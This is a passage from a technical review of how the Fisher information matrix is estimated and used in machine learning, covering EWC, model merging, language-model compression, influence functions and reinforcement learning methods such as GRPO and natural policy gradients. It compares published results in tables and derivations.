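The last column matters because Zhang and colleagues measured power laws of this kind near minima. If two parameters have values 10 and 1 and Fisher entries 0.0001 and 0.005, the products $\theta_j^2F_j$ are 0.01 and 0.005, so pruning removes the second parameter. Raising the entries to the power 1.5 changes the products to 0.0001 and 0.00035, so pruning removes the first instead. Real entries also scatter around such a law, so even a ranking by $F_j$ alone can change.

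### Five ways to compute the Fisher for EWC

The original EWC paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher, and public implementations differ. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways of computing it on two image benchmarks, Split MNIST (handwritten digits) and Split CIFAR-10 (photographs). Each splits ten classes into five tasks of two classes, which a network learns one after another, with a separate output layer for each task. The network for Split MNIST had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the one for Split CIFAR-10 was a small ResNet trained from scratch.

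The exact version averages over both possible labels of each image, weighted by the model's probabilities. Another version does the same for only 500 images. The sampled version draws one label per image from the model, and the empirical version uses the observed label. The last version squares the summed or averaged gradient of a batch of 128 observed labels. The table gives the final accuracy in percent at each version's best $\lambda$, averaged over 30 random seeds, with standard errors for the harder benchmark.

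| Diagonal in the penalty | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Total training time, Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 99.12 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.93 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 s |
| Empirical, batched | 99.11 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 s |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 s |

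On Split CIFAR-10, the exact Fisher gained 15.38 points over training without a penalty, and the empirical Fisher gained 13.75. The sampled Fisher beat the empirical one by only 0.49 points, which van de Ven calls inconclusive. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that gap is about 1.05 points. By the same calculation, the exact Fisher's 1.63-point lead over the empirical one is about 1.6 standard errors. Van de Ven describes the exact version as substantially better, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Comparing runs with matching seeds could give a more precise estimate.

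The exact and sampled versions estimate the same matrix, so the 1.14-point gap between them comes from sampling noise in the Fisher, chance differences between runs, or both. The empirical version, which uses the observed labels, took as long as the sampled one.

van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples when time is short. With two classes, this takes two gradients per image, but a language model's vocabulary is too large for it.

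The best penalty strength, $\lambda$, varied far more than the accuracy. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. This is consistent with averaging the gradients of a batch before squaring them, although the printed formula sums them. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper with a different implementation may therefore report a poor score for EWC that a better $\lambda$ would have improved.

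These experiments compare EWC with no penalty at all, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from weighting parameters differently. A penalty that treats all parameters alike would also keep the network close to its old state. Pang and colleagues provide such a comparison for language models, using LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics or code and then testing commonsense reasoning. L2-SP penalises the distance from the starting parameters with equal weights:

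| Model and fine-tuning task | Commonsense, L2-SP | Commonsense, EWC | Target task, L2-SP | Target task, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 29.8 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 52.5 | 50.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 28.9 | 29.1 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 41.5 | 39.9 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, code | 32.2 | 32.2 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
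| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 63.1 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 62.8 | 62.6 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B, code | 40.3 | 40.1 | 45.4 | 46.2 |

EWC retained more commonsense accuracy in two of the eight comparisons and learned the target task better in five. A stronger penalty generally improves retention but reduces learning of the target task, so testing each method at a single strength cannot show which has the better trade-off. The results do not show a consistent benefit from Fisher weights, whichever labels are used to compute them.

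### Adam's accumulator in place of the Fisher

Li and colleagues tested whether the squared-gradient accumulator that Adam has already computed during training could replace the diagonal Fisher. They tried it in six settings, each with a baseline that needs no Fisher:

| Setting | Diagonal Fisher | Adam's accumulator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher merging, eight T5-Large models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain averaging) |
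| Merging by gradient matching, RoBERTa | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain averaging) |
| Pruning 75% of an image network | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random choice) |
| FISH Mask, BERT-Large on GLUE | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
| Choosing a related task to train on first, BERT | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.14 (largest dataset) |
| EWC, Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 (no penalty) |

The figures are accuracies or average benchmark scores, except in the task-choice row, which gives the mean reciprocal rank for classification and regression tasks. This measure is 1 if the method always ranks the best task first and 0.5 if it always ranks that task second.

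The accumulator did about as well as the diagonal Fisher, but the "Fisher" in this study is the empirical Fisher. Both estimates use observed labels, so the study cannot show whether labels sampled from the model would have done better. It tests only the effects of squaring whole-batch gradients and averaging over training.

Some settings could hardly have revealed a difference between the methods. In merging by gradient matching, plain averaging came within 0.12 points of both. Averaging weighted by dataset size scored 95.92, and the diagonal Fisher scored 95.91. Fisher merging was very unstable. On one of its eight datasets, the diagonal Fisher scored 12.6 while plain averaging scored 45.1. When Li and colleagues merged each model's most accurate checkpoint instead of its last, the order of the methods reversed, and the diagonal Fisher scored 59.0 to the accumulator's 55.1.

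EWC was the only setting where the overall scale mattered. The accumulator reached 61.53 percent on Split CIFAR-100 with the $\lambda$ that suited the diagonal Fisher, no better than training without a penalty, but 75.30 percent with a suitable $\lambda$. Li and colleagues suggest multiplying $\lambda$ by the number of examples used for the original Fisher and then searching nearby, though they have no formal derivation for this rule.

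The length of the average had a smaller effect. Lowering Adam's decay constant from 0.999 to 0.95, which shortens the average from about 1,000 steps to about 20, reduced accuracy to 72.80 percent. The diagonal Fisher and the accumulator gave clearly different results in one harder test, a version of MNIST with shuffled pixels where the network had to choose among the classes of every task. EWC scored 48.25 percent with the diagonal Fisher and 29.64 percent with the accumulator, compared with 46.73 percent for training without a penalty.

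### Rankings and diagnostics in language models

Recent work on language models mostly uses observed labels to measure importance. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compress mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. The method starts from the link between the Fisher and KL divergence, which holds for the true Fisher, but replaces the model's outputs with the reference answers to 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

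He et al. first removed half of the experts from Qwen1.5-MoE. Choosing which experts to remove by their empirical Fisher preserved more of the model's ability than choosing by how often the model used them, their routing weights or the size of their parameters. They then ranked the 1.35 million hidden units inside the experts. Switching off the top twelve reduced GSM8K accuracy from 35.9 to 0.8 percent, while average accuracy on knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7 percent.

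This is strong evidence that the highest scores identify important units, but weaker evidence about the choice of labels. The twelve units scored about 1,000 times the average, so even a tenfold error would have left them near the top. Their activations were also 7 to 450 times the median, so a method that uses no labels might have found them.

The ranking was less reliable at the bottom. He et al. deleted the roughly 4 percent of parameters that were marked for removal on all eight of their test tasks. Knowledge, code and general reasoning stayed intact, but accuracy fell from 35.9 to 31.2 percent on GSM8K and from 13.0 to 8.7 percent on MATH, a harder set of problems.

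Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024) got a similar result from a coarser experiment in *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*. They perturbed half of BERT's parameters at a time, and the loss surface was much sharper for the half with the highest empirical Fisher scores than for the other half.

*MixSD* uses the empirical Fisher to explain forgetting after fine-tuning. For a total parameter change $\Delta$ in a model with $d$ parameters, the paper computes

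$$R = \frac{\Delta^\top \tilde F\,\Delta\,/\,\|\Delta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde F)/d}$$

where $\tilde F$ is the diagonal empirical Fisher from the 979 benchmark answers described earlier. A value above 1 means that the change concentrated on sensitive parameters. Any error in the overall scale of $\tilde F$ cancels. Over about 40 checkpoints per model size, $R$ correlated with forgetting far better than the squared length of the change did:

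| Qwen3 model | Correlation of $R$ with forgetting | Correlation of $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4B | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The paper describes the Fisher as a measure of curvature, but a simpler property could explain the correlation. With the full empirical Fisher,

$$\Delta^\top\tilde F\,\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(s_n^\top\Delta\right)^2$$

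where $s_n$ is the score of reference answer $n$. This is the average squared change, to first order, in the log-probabilities of the reference answers. The answers came from the same five benchmarks on which the paper measured forgetting. A large value therefore signals that fine-tuning has disturbed those answers, even if $\tilde F$ is a poor estimate of the curvature. The diagonal version approximates this quantity by ignoring products between different parameters.

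Pang and colleagues compared only whole layers and found that the average empirical Fisher is higher in layers that change their input more. Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between this average and the cosine similarity of a layer's input and output ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. Their method trains LoRA only in the layers with low similarity, which can be computed without labels or gradients. It beat a random choice of the same number of layers on all four models. Because the method selects layers by similarity alone, these gains provide little evidence about the accuracy of the empirical Fisher, which motivated the method.

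### Observed and sampled labels in compression

*Complete-SVD* offers a more direct comparison of labels in language models. Low-rank compression replaces each weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. The approximation changes the weights by some matrix $dW$, and the methods choose the smaller matrices to minimise

$$\left\| C_{\mathrm{in}}^{1/2}\, dW\, C_{\mathrm{out}}^{1/2} \right\|$$

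in which $C_{\mathrm{in}}$ comes from the layer's inputs and $C_{\mathrm{out}}$ measures how strongly changes in the layer's output affect the model's predictions. Multiplying $C_{\mathrm{out}}$ by a constant does not change the solution, but its directions matter, so this is a harder test than ranking parameters.

KFAC-SVD computes $C_{\mathrm{out}}$ from the observed next tokens, as in the empirical Fisher. KL-SVD estimates the true Fisher from labels drawn from the model. The table shows both after compression to 70 percent of the original parameters, with the amount of compression in each layer chosen automatically. Each cell gives the KFAC-SVD result first, then the KL-SVD result. The first three columns of results give perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) on three collections of text.

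| Model and allocation setting | WikiText-2 | C4 | PTB | Average accuracy, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 0 | 8.5 / 8.2 | 30.3 / 28.8 | 100.9 / 83.7 | 47.6 / 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 5 | 7.6 / 7.3 | 20.1 / 18.4 | 65.2 / 56.5 | 52.0 / 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, 0 | 15.6 / 13.1 | 82.8 / 65.0 | 162.5 / 117.5 | 45.8 / 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, 5 | 11.8 / 11.0 | 38.1 / 34.2 | 88.2 / 73.1 | 50.0 / 51.5 |
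| Qwen3 8B, 0 | 12.2 / 12.0 | 33.7 / 33.2 | 48.0 / 50.3 | 52.1 / 53.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, 5 | 13.0 / 13.4 | 34.8 / 35.7 | 66.6 / 69.0 | 52.8 / 52.8 |

Sampled labels gave lower perplexity than observed labels in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the four exceptions were all on Qwen3. Sampled labels also gave higher accuracy in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, sampled labels did better in three cases, observed labels did better in two, and one was a tie.

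The comparison favours the true Fisher, but the methods differed in computation as well as labels. KL-SVD used 64 backward passes per sequence for its estimate, whereas the gradient of the observed loss takes one. The table also uses fixed allocation settings, and KFAC-SVD's developers obtained better results at this compression level by tuning them for each case. When every layer was compressed equally, sampled labels again gave lower perplexity in 14 of 18 comparisons across two compression levels, but the KFAC-SVD results there came from its developers' own runs.

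Other choices could matter far more than the labels. With every layer of Llama 3 8B compressed to 90 percent of its parameters, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 8.8 for KFAC-SVD and 8.3 for KL-SVD. It was 2,570 for GFWSVD, which also uses observed labels but fits its factors to a limited number of whole-sequence gradients. The paper attributes this result to the low rank of the resulting matrix, a problem that KFAC-SVD reduces by using statistics from individual tokens.

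A more accurate Fisher was also not always the most useful matrix. The paper's own method gives changes in all logits equal weight, regardless of the tokens' probabilities. With matrices computed on WikiText-2, it gave lower perplexity than KL-SVD on C4 and PTB in all six cases where every layer was compressed equally, though KL-SVD had higher average accuracy in all six. The true Fisher concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns high probability in the calibration text, and those may be the wrong tokens to protect for other text.

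### Influence functions need the inverse

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing, without training it again. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of example $n$'s loss at the trained parameters. Removing the example subtracts $g_n/N$ from the gradient of the average loss, which was zero at the minimum. The parameters therefore have to move by a $\delta$ that satisfies $H\delta \approx g_n/N$, and a quantity $m$, such as the loss on a test question, changes by about

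$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1} g_n$$

This formula multiplies a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix, as an optimiser does. Without damping, a curvature estimate that is wrong only by a constant factor rescales every example's influence equally and leaves the ranking of examples unchanged. Errors in individual directions can change the ranking, and the inverse magnifies them most where the estimated curvature is smallest.

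The empirical Fisher fails completely in one simple case. Suppose the model has more parameters than training examples, the examples' gradients are linearly independent, and $m$ is the loss on training example $k$. Using the pseudo-inverse of $\tilde F = \frac1N\sum_n g_ng_n^\top$ in place of $H^{-1}$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\,g_k^\top \tilde F^{+} g_n = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k=n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

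According to this estimate, removing any training example would raise its own loss by exactly 1 and leave every other training example's loss unchanged, so two near-copies of the same question would appear unrelated. This parallels Wu and colleagues' result that an undamped empirical Fisher update lowers every example's loss equally. Damping restores some of the similarity between examples, but the scores then depend on how much damping the user chooses.

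Better curvature matrices improve influence estimates, at least in small networks. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and compared predicted influences with the results of retraining about 5,000 times per setting. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss–Newton matrix predicted the results best, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix with only its within-layer blocks. EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC that re-estimates the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions, came third, ahead of K-FAC.

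Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC usually caused the largest share of the matrix error, between 41 and 60 percent at different stages of training an eight-layer network. But an approximation's share of the matrix error did not always match its share of the loss in attribution quality. After ten passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused under 4 percent of the total matrix error but 72 percent of the total loss in attribution quality. After 1,000 passes, it caused only 5 percent of the loss in quality. The Gauss–Newton matrix equals the true Fisher for these losses, so even the true Fisher can be a poor substitute for the Hessian early in training.

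Hong and colleagues did not test the empirical Fisher. Their results justify some effort to get a more accurate matrix, but they do not show how much harm using observed labels would do. They also used no damping and discarded directions with very small curvature, and treating those directions differently might change the size of the differences.

Influence methods for large language models usually start from the Gauss–Newton matrix and approximate it with EK-FAC. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, did this with damping to choose instruction-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. Sampling labels from the model suits this approach because it gives an unbiased estimate of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Using observed labels would estimate the empirical Fisher instead, and would change both the directions EK-FAC uses and the squared gradients that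 set the curvature along each direction.

A better curvature matrix does not guarantee better data selection. Standard influence-based selection did worse than random selection in experiments by Heo and colleagues. They attribute this to redundancy among the examples with the highest individual scores, which tend to resemble one another. Their method, which subtracts the overlap between examples, beat the earlier selection methods on five of seven tasks.

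Sampling labels from the model, rather than using the observed ones, also adds relatively little computation to an influence method. The method already needs a gradient for every training example it scores, but it can fit the curvature matrix on a much smaller sample.

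## Measurements on the model's own samples in reinforcement learning

The empirical Fisher is biased because its responses come from people or from another model. In reinforcement learning, the current policy generates the training responses, and a program or a second model assigns each one a reward. Averaging the outer products of these responses' scores (the gradients of their log-probabilities) gives the sampled Fisher without extra generation. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, points out that training has to compute these scores anyway, and that this average, taken along the policy's own trajectory, is a consistent estimate.

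The estimate is unbiased only if every score has the same weight and every response comes from the current policy. Reinforcement learning for language models often breaks both conditions.

### Weighting by reward or advantage

The objective is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)]$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[r\,s_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[A\,s_\theta]$$

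where the advantage $A$ is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting the average leaves the gradient unchanged because the mean score is zero, but it usually makes estimates less noisy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

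The gradient of each response is therefore its score times a weight, and squaring it also squares the weight. In the yes/no model with $p = 0.9$, suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0:

| Weight on the score | Weight for "yes" | Weight for "no" | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Reward minus its mean | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.066 |
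| GRPO advantage | 0.33 | −3 | 0.73 |

Every row uses the same policy, but only the unweighted average equals the true Fisher. Adam squares batch gradients that include the advantages, so sampling responses from the policy is not enough to make its accumulator a Fisher estimate.

The difference is largest when all responses to a prompt earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the advantage-weighted outer product is also zero. The Fisher is still 0.09, because changing the parameter changes how often the model answers "yes".

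This can also happen by chance. With $p = 0.9$, all eight responses in a group are "yes" 43 percent of the time. The group then contributes nothing to the gradient or to its square, even though a large enough change in the policy would lower the expected reward. With raw rewards as weights, the weighted average equals the Fisher if every response earns 1 and is zero if every response earns 0, although the two cases are equivalent for learning.

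### Stale, truncated and reheated samples

Sampling from a slightly different distribution also biases the unweighted average. In the table, the current policy still has $p = 0.9$, and the program computes the scores under that policy:

| Source of the responses | Share of "yes" | Average squared score |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Older policy with $p = 0.8$ | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
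| Only the likeliest token allowed | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Stale responses are common because methods such as GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the responses come from an older policy. Multiplying each outer product by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one removes the bias. But for long responses, this ratio is a product over tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes one percent more likely, the ratio is about 21,000, so a few responses can dominate the average.

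Truncated sampling is also common. Standard decoding methods select from a small set of likely tokens, typically fewer than 100 (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025, *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*). Reweighting cannot correct for tokens that the sampler never selects. Computing the scores under the truncated distribution instead gives an unbiased estimate of the truncated policy's Fisher. In the yes/no model, that policy always answers "yes", so its Fisher is zero.

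### The curvature of expected reward

Even a perfect estimate of the Fisher is not an estimate of the reward's curvature. Differentiating the expected reward twice, and using $\nabla^2 p_\theta / p_\theta = s_\theta s_\theta^\top + \nabla^2 \log p_\theta$, gives

$$\nabla^2 J = \sum_y r\,\nabla^2 p_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[A\left(s_\theta s_\theta^\top + \nabla^2\log p_\theta\right)\right]$$

The advantage can replace the reward here because the bracket averages to zero under the policy. The Fisher is the curvature of the KL divergence between the current policy and a nearby one, and that divergence does not depend on the reward. In the yes/no model, the Fisher is $p(1-p)$ and the second derivative of the expected reward is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$:

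| Probability of the rewarded answer | Fisher | Second derivative of expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.072 |

The Fisher is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, but the reward curves upward at one and downward at the other. At 0.5, the Fisher is largest and the reward has no curvature. If every response earns the same reward, $\nabla^2 J$ is zero whatever the Fisher is.

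The reward also links the tokens in a multi-token response. Suppose the model answers two independent questions, answering "yes" to each with probability $p$, set by a shared logit, and earns 1 only if both answers are "yes". The expected reward is $p^2$. At $p = 0.5$, its second derivative with respect to the logit is 0.125, all of which comes from products between the two tokens' scores. Those products average to zero in the Fisher, as shown earlier, but not when weighted by the reward.

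Kakade derived the corresponding Hessian for the average reward in a general decision problem. Two of its three terms depend on how the value of an action changes with the parameters, and the Fisher contains no information about those two terms. The third involves the policy's curvature but weights it by the actions' values, which do not enter the Fisher. Kakade concluded that the Fisher does not necessarily converge to the Hessian, even close to the best policy. He also noted that the Hessian may be of little use far from a maximum, where it can have the wrong sign.

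Later work tried to include the reward information that the Fisher lacks. The part of the Hessian that most resembles the Fisher is $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla^2 \log p_\theta]$, which equals $-F$ if every response has reward 1. *An Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) identifies the Fisher's lack of reward information as the difference between the two. Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, build preconditioners from selected parts of the Hessian and report significantly better results than with the natural gradient on problems such as Tetris and robot-arm control. However, adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla^2 \log p_\theta]$ by $-cF$ but leaves the whole Hessian unchanged, so a preconditioner that keeps only this term depends on the zero point of the reward scale.

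The Fisher does enter the objective's curvature if training adds a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. When the trained policy matches the reference, as it usually does at the start, the penalty adds $-\beta F$ to the Hessian. *Approximate Newton policy gradient algorithms* (2021) similarly finds that when the objective includes a bonus on the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), the natural gradient's preconditioner approximates the second derivatives that the bonus adds. Training on verifiable rewards often omits the KL penalty, and the Fisher then doesn't enter the curvature in this way.

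### Natural policy gradients and trust regions

The Fisher is useful in reinforcement learning mainly because a policy collects its own data. A step that barely changes the expected reward can still greatly change the distribution of responses, which the next batch is drawn from. Kakade's natural policy gradient, $F^{-1}\nabla J$, limits this change. In the yes/no model, the natural gradient equals 1 at every $p$, while the plain gradient, $p(1-p)$, is only 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. The natural gradient therefore still makes progress when the rewarded answer is rare, provided the policy samples that answer often enough to estimate the gradient.

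In one of Kakade's tests, a two-state problem with exact gradients, the natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster than the ordinary gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, the policy had almost stopped visiting one of the states. Kakade added about $10^{-3}I$ at every step to keep $F$ invertible, because the policies became nearly deterministic and their scores approached zero.

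Trust-region methods choose the step size by limiting the KL divergence. With the quadratic approximation, the largest first-order gain in reward for a divergence of at most $\epsilon$ comes from

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\nabla J^\top F^{-1}\nabla J}}\;F^{-1}\nabla J$$

Trust Region Policy Optimization (Schulman et al., 2015) is based on this idea. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and GRPO avoid the matrix. They take the ratio of each response's or token's current probability to its probability under the old policy that generated it, and stop rewarding further changes once the ratio passes a limit. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) replaces the fixed limit with one that varies with the old policy.

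*ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) describes PPO and GRPO as efficient approximations to the natural policy gradient and proposes a more direct one. The method computes the score $v$ of each response separately in each layer, estimates $v^\top F v$ from other sampled responses, and divides $v$ by the square root of that estimate before multiplying by the advantage. Because the Fisher estimate excludes the advantage, a large reward is not mistaken for high sensitivity.

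Abrahamsen tested the method on Qwen3 0.6B with GSM8K. Dividing by either the Fisher norm or the ordinary length of $v$ raised the validation score, but only the Fisher norm reduced the policy's drift from its starting point. The evidence comes from only a few runs of one small model. The norm estimate also assumes that gradient contributions from different positions are uncorrelated. This would hold on average for token scores, but the contributions are not exactly token scores because activations at one position also affect later tokens.

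A second version of the method accounts for overlap between responses. If the rows of $S$ are the scores of the sampled responses and $a$ is the vector of their advantages, the update is

$$\Delta = S^\top(SS^\top + cI)^{-1}a$$

This has the same form as the empirical Fisher update that Wu and colleagues studied, but it replaces training answers with sampled responses and the vector of ones with advantages. Without damping, and if the scores are linearly independent, to first order it changes each sampled response's log-probability by exactly its advantage. Responses with tiny scores therefore cause very large parameter changes here too, even though sampling from the policy removes the label bias. Abrahamsen used substantial damping, equal to the average eigenvalue of $SS^\top$.

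*Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)* (2026) uses a related matrix identity to turn the damped natural gradient into an ordinary policy gradient with transformed advantages. Its experiments cover simulated robots and video games, not language models. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also bases its theory on the natural policy gradient, but it assumes the Fisher matrix is computed exactly, so it does not address estimation errors.

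During training, Melo and colleagues predict the change in expected reward from each token using the gradient and Hessian, and the change in the policy using the Fisher. They then drop tokens whose predicted changes fall outside set limits. To reduce computation, they model only the last layer, where the logits are linear in the parameters and $\nabla^2 \log p_\theta$ for a token is minus the Fisher in the logits. Their Hessian is a sum of per-token terms, so it omits the cross-token products that produced all the curvature in the two-question example.

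They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with a learning rate five times higher and batches twelve times smaller than in a standard GRPO setup. GRPO and two other baselines collapsed under these settings, but the method with token selection remained stable. It needed 30 times fewer responses than GRPO at its standard settings to reach the same accuracy on MATH, and nine times fewer to match its average accuracy on eight benchmarks. It rejected at most about 8 percent of tokens.

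Part of this speed-up comes from the more aggressive settings, which also made the baselines learn faster before they collapsed. The Fisher-based estimate of policy change was much larger in the unstable runs than in the stable ones. This difference supports using the Fisher to monitor policy changes, but does not show that the Fisher approximates the curvature of the reward.

### Does the Fisher predict where gradients are large?

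Reinforcement learning often changes only a small share of a model's parameters noticeably. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng propose that the diagonal Fisher explains where those changes occur. They write the expected gradient of parameter $j$ as the average of its score $s_j$ times a signal $a$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|g_j| = \left|\mathbb{E}[a\,s_j]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,\sqrt{F_j}$$

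with all averages over the policy's own responses. In reinforcement learning, $a$ is the advantage, and $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is the variance of the reward for a given prompt, averaged over prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1, its square root is at most one half. A parameter with a small Fisher value therefore has a small expected gradient, whatever the model is learning to do. The reverse need not hold, because the advantages and scores can cancel.

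For supervised data, $a$ is the response's probability in the data divided by its probability under the model, minus 1. The mean of $a^2$ is the $\chi^2$ divergence between data and model, which also appeared in Thomas and colleagues' bound on the gap between the two Fisher matrices. If the data contain a single 500-token response to a prompt and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the square root of this divergence is about 275 billion, and the bound on the gradient barely constrains it. That bound is useful for supervised fine-tuning only when the distribution of training responses is close to the model's own.

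Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng compared Fisher values with gradient sizes on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They computed their Fisher estimate from 800 prompts with one response each, and estimated the gradient from 300 other prompts with eight responses each. Before training, the top 1 percent of parameters by Fisher value contained 47.40 percent of the top 1 percent by gradient size, compared with the 1 percent expected from a random choice.

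Sampling noise may account for some of this overlap. The noise in a parameter's estimated gradient generally grows with the size of its scores, so a parameter with a high Fisher value can have a large estimated gradient even if its true gradient is zero. Using separate prompts for the two estimates does not remove this effect.

Their training runs are stronger evidence. Before training, they selected the parameters with the highest Fisher values and froze all the others. They then trained for 1,000 updates. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged over four training seeds. The model scored 22.65 percent before training and 56.41 percent after training with all parameters.

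| Parameters trained | Chosen by Fisher | Chosen at random | Share of full gain, Fisher choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65 | 23.21 | 79.98% |
| 0.1% | 51.41 | 23.90 | 85.21% |
| 0.5% | 54.00 | 26.42 | 92.87% |
| 1% | 55.03 | 31.07 | 95.90% |
| 5% | 56.01 | 47.59 | 98.82% |

Selecting 0.1 percent of the parameters by their Fisher values recovered most of the gain, while selecting the same share at random recovered almost none. At 5 percent, even random selection recovered about three quarters of the gain.

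All these runs used AdamW with the same learning rate. Adam tends to move parameters by similar amounts, so the same step changes the policy more if the trainable parameters are sensitive. A higher learning rate might therefore have narrowed the gap for the randomly chosen parameters. Parameters with high Fisher values were sufficient for most of the learning in this setting, but the results don't rule out that other parameters could support it too.

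The set of high-Fisher parameters also changed slowly. Of the parameters in the top 1 percent before training, 73 percent were still there after 1,000 updates of full training. This helps explain why a selection made only at the start remained useful.

### Why are most Fisher values small?

The Fisher of one next-token prediction is the variance, under the model's probabilities, of how sensitive each token's logit is to a parameter. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng compared this variance with the variance when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Averaged over all parameters, the variance under the model's probabilities was 0.16 times the uniform one before training and 0.04 times after 1,000 updates. They conclude that the logits of likely next tokens tend to be similarly sensitive to a parameter.

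However, a low ratio does not by itself show that the sensitivities are similar, because a confident model would also have a low ratio. Suppose there are only two tokens and a parameter affects their logits very differently. The variance is 0.0099 times the squared difference in sensitivity when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.25 times that squared difference when they are equal. The ratio is about 0.04, although the sensitivities are very different.

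Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng acknowledge that their comparison changes both how concentrated the probabilities are and which tokens receive them. Their calculation draws pairs of tokens and counts identical pairs, which are common when the model is confident, as a difference of zero. Restricting the comparison to pairs of different tokens would show how much of the effect comes from those tokens having similar sensitivities. Under either explanation, the Fisher is small on the model's own text, so the bound on the gradient holds.

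### Fisher values and reward variance in GRPO

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* uses the Fisher for a different purpose, to explain why dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps training. It assumes that each question has one correct response and that the policy is a softmax over fixed features. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, the reward variance is $V_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, and the paper proves that

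$$\|\nabla^2 J_i\| \le 4X^2\,V_i$$

where $X$ limits the size of the features. A question the model almost always or almost never answers correctly therefore has little reward curvature and can tolerate a larger step. GRPO provides one by dividing the question's gradient by $\sqrt{V_i}$.

In the yes/no model, the plain gradient is $V$, the GRPO gradient is $\sqrt V$ and the natural gradient is 1. At $p = 0.01$, these are 0.0099, 0.0995 and 1, so GRPO's division moves the plain gradient partway to the natural gradient. With many shared parameters, the division still changes only each question's weight, while the natural gradient also changes the direction of each question's contribution.

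*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* tested the link between curvature and reward variance by estimating the diagonal Fisher from responses sampled from the policy and summing its entries for each prompt. It reports a statistically significant correlation of 0.41 between this sum and the reward variance when both came from the same checkpoint. There was no significant correlation when they came from different checkpoints, as one would expect if the variance reflects only the current policy's sensitivity.

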